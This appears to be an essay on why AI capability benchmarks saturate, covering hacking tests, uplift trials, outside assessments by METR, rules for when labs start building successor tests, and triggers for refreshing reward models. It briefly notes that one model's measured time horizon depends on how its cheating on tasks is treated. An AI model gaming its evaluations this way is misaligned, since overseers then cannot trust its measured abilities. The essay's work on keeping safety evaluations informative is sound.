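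Models had outgrown public hacking tests earlier. David Slater, a co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, said that its AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that Slater's team had dismissed these benchmarks as "useless" by late 2025. Armadin sells AI hacking services, so it may have a commercial interest in this claim. Cybench was not yet saturated at that point, but it was within about six months, so the team's judgment was only slightly early.

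### The forecast for mid-2027

In early 2026 a METR employee, writing on LessWrong in a personal capacity, predicted that if progress continued at its current rate, by mid-2027 no score on any benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in frontier models. The essay's main reason was that harder tests take more money and time to make, so models may saturate a test before its makers finish it.

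By December 2026 the forecast looked close to coming true for hacking. A government institute had built its hardest test since April, and two models had already beaten it. METR also found that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which suggests that progress had not slowed.

The case is weaker for abilities that require judgement. METR's staff still found the models' evaluation designs lacking, and a company could cite such results as evidence that its model can't run a research programme. But the tests of judgement that models still fail tend to need human scorers, and they may be too small or subjective to support a firm conclusion.

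Many benchmarks could remain unsaturated in mid-2027 without proving the forecast wrong. FrontierMath Erdős may remain unsaturated, for example, but a model can be dangerous without solving an open problem in mathematics. But the forecast covers every benchmark and every dangerous ability, so it would be wrong if models still failed even one good test of a dangerous ability. It will probably be right about hacking but too broad overall.

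The essay also argues that if models acquire a dangerous ability, no matter when, a correct test will show it, and harder tests cannot bring back a reassuring result. A developer would then need a different kind of evidence that shows its safeguards can contain the ability.

### Trials with people

One substitute for benchmarks is to measure what people can do with a model's help. A randomised trial does this quite directly, but slowly. The LessWrong essay mentions a trial on biological weapons risk that took months. If a trial takes four months and horizons double every 3.6 months, the models it tested will be more than one doubling behind the latest ones by the time it ends.

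Trials have also become harder to run well. METR's first trial found that early 2025 models slowed down experienced open-source developers. Its follow-up suggested that newer models speed developers up, but METR now considers the method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or left out tasks because they expected AI to make the work faster, so the trial probably understated the speedup. Many also ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to interpret.

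METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems. Everyone had the same task of speeding up a model fine-tuning script, and METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. Nobody had to work without AI, so participants had less reason to refuse.

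Because no group worked unaided, however, the pilot can't show how much either model adds in total. It also covers only one task. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to time its tasks. At that rate, eight hours would cost $400 a person, which is affordable for a pilot but adds up in a trial large enough to detect small effects. By the time METR published the results on 30 November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2.

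### Expert judgement

Asking experts is faster and cheaper than running a trial. Anthropic's survey is one example, but the experts don't have to work for the developer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. Epoch AI published these results eight days after Fable 5.2's release, far sooner than a typical trial could have produced any.

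This kind of test can still set an upper limit on a model's abilities where automated benchmarks can't, and its judges aren't selling a model. But its scope is narrow, since a model that falls short as an Epoch AI researcher might be an excellent hacker. Outsiders who judge dangerous abilities also lack much of what a developer's staff know, though the public has good reason to discount the staff's opinion of their own product.

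### Outside assessors

An outside assessor with access to a company's private information could in principle know what insiders know and still be independent. METR has come closest to this, and its November 2026 summary of its work on Claude Mythos 5.2 is unusually open about the terms. The table compares these terms with those of two other METR assessments from 2026.

| Subject | What METR could use | Company's control over publication | Main finding |
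|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | the model with and without safeguards, its raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the text | horizon depends on the treatment of cheating |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | the model, a questionnaire, an interview with a researcher | Anthropic could review and edit the text | a substantial step up on checkable tasks |
| Anthropic's pace of progress | much more internal information, over eleven weeks | Anthropic redacted much of the evidence | progress about twice as fast as before |

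METR did the Mythos 5.2 work under an unpaid agreement, which removes one conflict of interest. But in each case the company decided what METR could see and had some control over what METR published. When a report mentions nothing alarming, readers can't tell whether the assessor found nothing alarming or wasn't allowed to describe what it found.

These assessments can still change informed opinion. After the report on Anthropic's pace, Lifland and colleagues all began forecasting that AI systems able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. They did so even though METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

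Deeper assessments take longer. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and its observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before it published them. For that model, METR relied partly on what Anthropic's staff told it, so it could have repeated any mistakes they made in judging the model. The deeper assessment of Anthropic reduced that risk but took eleven weeks, and at the current pace the leading time horizon would grow by about 60% in that time.

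## How should a lab schedule its evaluator upgrades?

A lab should start building its next test while the current one still has at least one lead time of useful life left. Lead time is the time from the decision to build a test to the day people can use it. Starting early takes no extra work, and a lab that waits for the current test to fail will have no working test for the whole lead time. In July 2026, OpenAI retracted its advice to use SWE-Bench Pro, five months after giving it, and had no successor to recommend. If a successor takes six months to build, somebody would have had to start in January, the month before OpenAI recommended Pro, to have it ready by July.

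### The score at which to start

On the logit scale, the leading score rises by a roughly constant amount r each month, so over a lead time of T months it rises by r × T. A lab should therefore start work on a successor when:

logit(leading score) = logit(retirement score) - r × T

Suppose a lab plans to retire a test when the leading score reaches 80%, a logit of 1.39. At the SWE-Bench Pro slope of about 0.325 logits a month, the leading score rises by 1.95 logits in six months. To start the upgrade six months before retirement, the lab should begin when the leading score is at 1.39 - 1.95 = -0.56 logits, or 36%.

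| Lead time | Start when the leading score is | The same, if progress is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 36% |
| 6 months | 36% | 7.5% |
| 9 months | 18% | 1.1% |
| 12 months | 7.5% | 0.2% |

Doubling the pace has the same effect as doubling the lead time, because only their product matters. Allowing for forecast error works the same way. Past forecasts suggest planning on only half the forecast time, so a lab with a six-month lead time should start on the successor when scores reach 7.5%. Scores at release were 2% on FrontierMath and 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, so for tests like these the lab would start at about the time of release.

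If AI progress speeds up further, a lab would need to start its upgrades even earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. At twice the pace, with the margin for error included, the starting score for a six-month project falls to 0.2%, too low for a test with a few hundred tasks to measure.

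At that pace, a lab would also have to build more than one test at a time. If scores rise as fast as they do on SWE-Bench Pro, a test introduced when models score 10% and retired when they score 80% lasts 11 months. At twice that rate, it lasts only five and a half. If each test takes six months to build, the lab has to start the third before it finishes the second.

The rule also needs a slope. A new test has no history to estimate one from, so a lab can use a slope from similar tests at first, but it has to measure scores the same way throughout. On SWE-Bench Pro, using GPT-5's higher-budget score of 41.8% instead of its low-budget 23.3% gives a gentler slope and a starting score of 52% instead of 36%. Both methods give the same start date, about two months after the first result. But a lab that tracked the low-budget scores and waited for 52% would start about two months late.

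Work on replacing a safety test has to start even earlier because the test stops being useful at a low score. If a test can rule out a dangerous ability only while models score below 20%, a team that needs six months to build a replacement has to start when the leading score is 3%. On a pass-or-fail hacking range, models may go straight from failing to passing. Recording how many steps of the attack each model completes may give the team some warning. Otherwise, the team should always be building a harder range.

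### Building for models that don't exist yet

A test also has to be hard enough for the models that will exist when it is ready. Suppose today's best model scores 10% on a draft. If scores rise at the SWE-Bench Pro slope, the leading score will be 44% after six months of building. At twice that slope, it will be 85%, and the test will already be due for retirement when it is ready.

For the best model to score 10% on a test released in six months, today's best model would have to score only 1.6% on it. A pilot can't confirm this very precisely, because one or two successes in 100 tasks are hard to tell from none. A team does better to include tasks of widely varying difficulty. Some will turn out to be too easy, but the others may still be useful.

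### What new tests cost

GPQA cost about $100,000, or roughly $500 for each of the 198 questions in its Diamond subset. Tests of long tasks cost far more. A METR employee estimated that adding 50 32-hour tasks to METR's suite, with two people timed on each, would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, before paying anyone to design the tasks. The same employee predicted that existing benchmarks would stop ruling out dangerous abilities by mid-2027.

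That estimate works out to more than $300 an hour. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, 3,200 hours would cost $160,000, but METR would also have to pay for failed attempts, and people who can finish a 32-hour research task probably charge well above the minimum. A million dollars is plausible, but a lab that needs only rough task lengths could spend much less.

METR's schedule shows how long an upgrade can take. The tasks behind its original time horizons had mostly taken people eight hours or less, so it needed longer ones (METR, 2026). In January, METR said that even its updated suite had few tasks the newest models couldn't do, and that harder measurements were a priority. Kinniment and colleagues published results from the new tasks on 20 November, about ten months later. The lead time could be longer, since some of the work may have begun before January.

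The gap affected METR's assessments. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities. It said that setting one by testing alone would require more hard, production-ready tasks. METR still judged, based partly on other evidence, including some from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

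By September, METR was relying mainly on Anthropic for information. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used a questionnaire, an interview with a member of staff and Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. It had ten business days of access to the model and ran a few of its own tests. When an evaluator's replacement is late, an outside assessor can therefore lose some independence as well as precision.

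### Can the supply of tests keep up?

The METR employee doubts that it can, because models may saturate harder tests before anyone finishes building them. In March 2026, Cotra made the narrower prediction that METR might struggle to make software tasks that could measure agents' true time horizons through the end of the year. METR published a measurement in November, but its earlier suite had been close to saturation for most of the year.

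Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, a senior research engineer who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, are more optimistic. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham suggests judging the cost of benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue. A million dollars is at most 0.01% of these companies' budgets, which are in the tens of billions. Adamczewski adds that tests become more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, so people should be willing to pay more for them.

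Money is a tighter limit for outside groups. METR estimated that it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of work, including measuring capabilities. A million-dollar timing exercise would take a fifth of that. Labs can easily afford to fund more tests, but someone has to make sure their money doesn't give them control over the results.

Time is the harder problem, because a team can't divide all the work. Timing people on tasks is easy to split up, since 20 specialists could make 100 attempts at 32-hour tasks in about four weeks. Adamczewski also thinks three engineers would have built his latest benchmark much faster than one did. But Burnham personally reviews every problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved research problems, and he says finding suitable ideas takes longer than the technical work.

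When pressed, Adamczewski guessed that AI had doubled his speed, but noted that people are bad at estimating this. If AI halved the whole lead time from six months to three, that would offset a doubling in the pace of progress, and the lab could still wait until 36% to start. If AI doubled the speed of only two thirds of the work, the lead time would fall to four months and the lab would have to start at 23%.

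Burnham also suggests releasing a small set of tasks early. If models solve them right away, the team can drop the idea before spending six months on it. He thinks a benchmark that is saturated on release is still worth having, because it shows that models can do something people weren't sure they could do.

Burnham points out that whenever a model fails at a task somebody wants done, even after half a day's effort to get it to work, that task could become a benchmark. People are therefore unlikely to run out of tests altogether, and the supply of tests that describe or rank models can probably keep up. But this doesn't help a safety team much, since a model can fail at many useful jobs and still be dangerous. The pessimistic view, that new tests won't keep up with models, is more convincing for safety tests, particularly in hacking, where models have been improving quickly.

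### Having AI design the tests

A lab could shorten its lead time much further if AI could design good evaluations, but in November METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Still, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The findings are hard to reconcile unless a design could clear METR's bar without being useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so it would be unwise to forecast when the designs will become useful.

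Burnham wasn't impressed with the open problems that models suggested. Adamczewski found that models were poor at choosing programs for his benchmark but could list so many that he could ask for a long list and pick from it. Newer models' suggestions met more of his criteria. Burnham guessed that AI would be able to build a whole benchmark on request in six months to three years, probably towards the later end. For now, a lab can plan on AI speeding up the coding and checking, but people still have to choose the tasks.

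### Tests that are easy to make harder

Lead times are shorter when a team can reuse the same grading system for harder tasks. Adamczewski designed MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with METR, for this purpose. The model gets an existing program's documentation and a working copy that it can run but not look inside. It must then write a new program that does exactly the same thing. The new program's output should match the original's, so no person has to judge the result.

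The difficulty depends largely on the program. The smallest programs are simple utilities with tens or hundreds of lines of code, and the largest the team had prepared by the time of the podcast had about 100,000. In principle, the same set-up could use programs with tens of millions of lines. When a model solves one program, the team can add a bigger one. The wide range of difficulty should also flatten the score curve, which makes the benchmark last longer.

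Models still progressed faster than Adamczewski expected, and they saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark's release. The hardest program that a model had definitely recreated was a tool of about 16,000 lines that converts Markdown text into web pages. Adamczewski guessed that an engineer without AI would need several weeks to recreate it. Models made substantial progress on a harder program but did not finish it, even after processing about a billion tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write.

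MirrorCode can only test work with a precise specification, so a model that does well on it may still be poor at deciding what to build. Models may also have seen the source code of some of its reference programs in training. The design doesn't transfer easily to abilities such as persuasion, where no reference program can supply the right output.

Another option is to use problems that nobody has solved. They have no answers to leak, and for FrontierMath: Open Problems, each contributor writes a program to check proposed solutions. But once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training, so a lab that wants to compare models should test them all at the same time. Unsolved problems also have unknown difficulty, so models could solve almost none of a set for years and then most of it within months.

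A lab can also draw tasks from research newer than the model's training data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) introduced InnovationEval in October. The test asks a model to find a machine learning technique as good as one in a recent paper it has never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A lab could renew the test by choosing a newer paper. But the first version uses only one paper, so it is weak evidence of how models would do on other research problems.

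Some evaluations can use existing judges. Burnham cites the International Mathematical Olympiad, where two judges score each answer using a detailed rubric and Google submitted its model's answers anonymously. Academic peer review and short story contests could work similarly. These tests take little time to build, but the Olympiad happens only once a year, far too seldom to track the leading models. Burnham suggests testing models about every four months on tasks they obviously can't do yet. At the SWE-Bench Pro slope, the leading score would rise from 10% to 29% between two such tests, so a lab with a six-month lead time would still see the score before it reached 36%.

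### Auditing before release

A lab should include an audit in a test's lead time rather than wait until the test has failed. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems a year and a half after releasing it, when models had already solved about half of the main set.

OpenAI's July audit of SWE-Bench Pro is a useful model for how to do this. An automated filter flagged tasks, which AI agents and engineers then reviewed separately. The engineers made 1,430 reviews and agreed with the agents about the type of fault in 74% of cases. No flagged task had "not broken" as the engineers' most common verdict.

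The filter therefore seems to raise few false alarms, and a lab could use it to decide where to spend its engineers' time. OpenAI reviewed only the 286 flagged tasks in depth, so the number of faults the filter missed in the other 445 is unknown. A lab could estimate how many faults the filter misses by having engineers also check a random sample of the unflagged tasks.

### Linking the old scores to the new

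When a lab replaces a test, it also needs to know how scores on the new one compare with scores on the old one. The way to find out is to run the same models on both. Suppose that two models score 50% and 80% on the old test, but 10% and 30% on the new one. In logits, the pairs are (0, -2.20) and (1.39, -0.85), and the line through them is:

logit(new) = -2.20 + 0.97 × logit(old)

A later model that scores 80% on the new test would have scored about 97.5% on the old one. The lab can use this line to continue its old trend and forecast from it, but it should base the line on more than two models so that one unusual result doesn't distort it.

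A lab can link an old test to its replacement only while both tests work. On a 500-question test, luck in the choice of questions typically moves a score of 50% by 0.09 logits, which is about a week of progress at the SWE-Bench Pro slope. It moves a score of 98% by 0.32 logits, or a month. A lab that waits until the old test is saturated will therefore get a much less precise link. Labs should plan for the tests to overlap for at least two or three model releases, and include that time in the lead time.

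Keeping some old tasks in the new test also helps. Fithian put METR's tasks and models on one scale using item-response theory, which jointly estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. A lab could do the same with a mix of old and new tasks. This is safer than assuming that two tasks are equally hard for AI because they take people the same time. That assumption may be one reason why METR's old and new time horizons don't line up.

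### Deciding in advance when to retire a test

A lab has a reason to keep using a test if it has just scored well on it, and to call the test flawed if it scored badly. Writing the rule for retiring a test before the scores come in removes most of this temptation.

Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index could serve as such a rule, but only if the lab fixes every detail of the calculation in advance. Otherwise, the lab could often get the verdict it wanted by choosing the settings afterwards. When they compared the top three models instead of the top five, only 48% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category. When they used the full number of questions instead of its square root, only 18% did.

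The rule should also require a score near the test's ceiling, so that the lab doesn't discard a test on which models are only temporarily stuck. For example, a lab's rule might be to stop using a coding test to rank models when the top five are statistically tied on two successive checks and the best has reached 90% of the audited ceiling. The lab would set a separate, much lower score for starting work on the test's successor. If an audit changes the ceiling, the lab should recalculate both scores.

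### Triggers for reward models and rubrics

Reward models and rubrics go out of date as the policy changes, so they need to be upgraded based on measurements instead of fixed dates. A lab can check the evaluator at regular intervals during training and refresh it when a measurement crosses a limit.

The most direct way to test a reward model is to measure its agreement with fresh human labels. At each check, people pick the better answer in pairs from the current policy, including many high-scoring answers, and the lab calculates how often the reward model scores the chosen answer higher.

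A fall of a few points in a reward model's accuracy can matter. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 65.7% when researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones. If a lab refreshes its reward model whenever agreement falls five points below a starting level of 72%, chance alone would trigger a refresh about 13% of the time with 100 labelled pairs per check, and about 1% of the time with 400. The lab can save money by checking 100 pairs often and labelling another 300 only when the first result looks bad.

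For rubrics, the lab can track the share of rollout groups in which every answer gets the same score. Chen and colleagues' method started with a 40% threshold for a related measure, but no study has established the best threshold, so a lab would do better to watch for a clear rise above its own starting level.

The lab also has to check why the answers tie. If they all score near the maximum, the rubric needs harder criteria. If they all score near zero, the prompts are probably too hard for the policy, and a new rubric may not help. If the answers are almost identical, the policy has lost variety, which is a fault in training, not in the rubric.

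A noisy judge can hide ties by giving equally good answers slightly different scores. To check, the lab can have the judge grade the same answers twice. If the two grades for one answer differ about as much as the grades of different answers do, the rubric effectively no longer distinguishes between the answers.

A lab should track both measurements for reward models too. Liu and colleagues cite research finding that a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily train a policy better if it gives the policy's answers very similar scores. They also list monitoring, refreshing and updating as costs that last as long as a reward model is in use. A lab that budgets only for the first version will have to find money for new labels in the middle of a training run.

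### What the labs have committed to

The labs' safety frameworks give more detail on how often to run tests than on when to replace them. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or after six months' worth of other improvements. Its February 2026 policy instead commits the company to a risk report every three to six months.

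OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests each time effective compute doubled. The April 2025 version dropped that rule and tied testing mainly to releases. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the training that follows the main run.

These intervals are long compared with how quickly a test can expire. At the SWE-Bench Pro slope, a leading score of 20% becomes 40% in three months and 64% in six. A lab that checks its scores only twice a year could find a safety test well below its limit at one assessment and useless at the next. The lead time therefore has to include the time between checks.

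Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework comes closest to the starting rule. It sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level of ability before the next round of tests, and allows for more frequent tests or different thresholds if progress is fast. This lead time is for preparing safeguards rather than new tests. OpenAI wrote in its July audit that the tests behind its safety decisions need to be valid and informative, but it gave no deadline for replacing tests that aren't.

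A lab could close this gap by publishing, for every safety test, the current leading score and the score at which it will start work on a successor. Outsiders could then see whether the lab had started on time.
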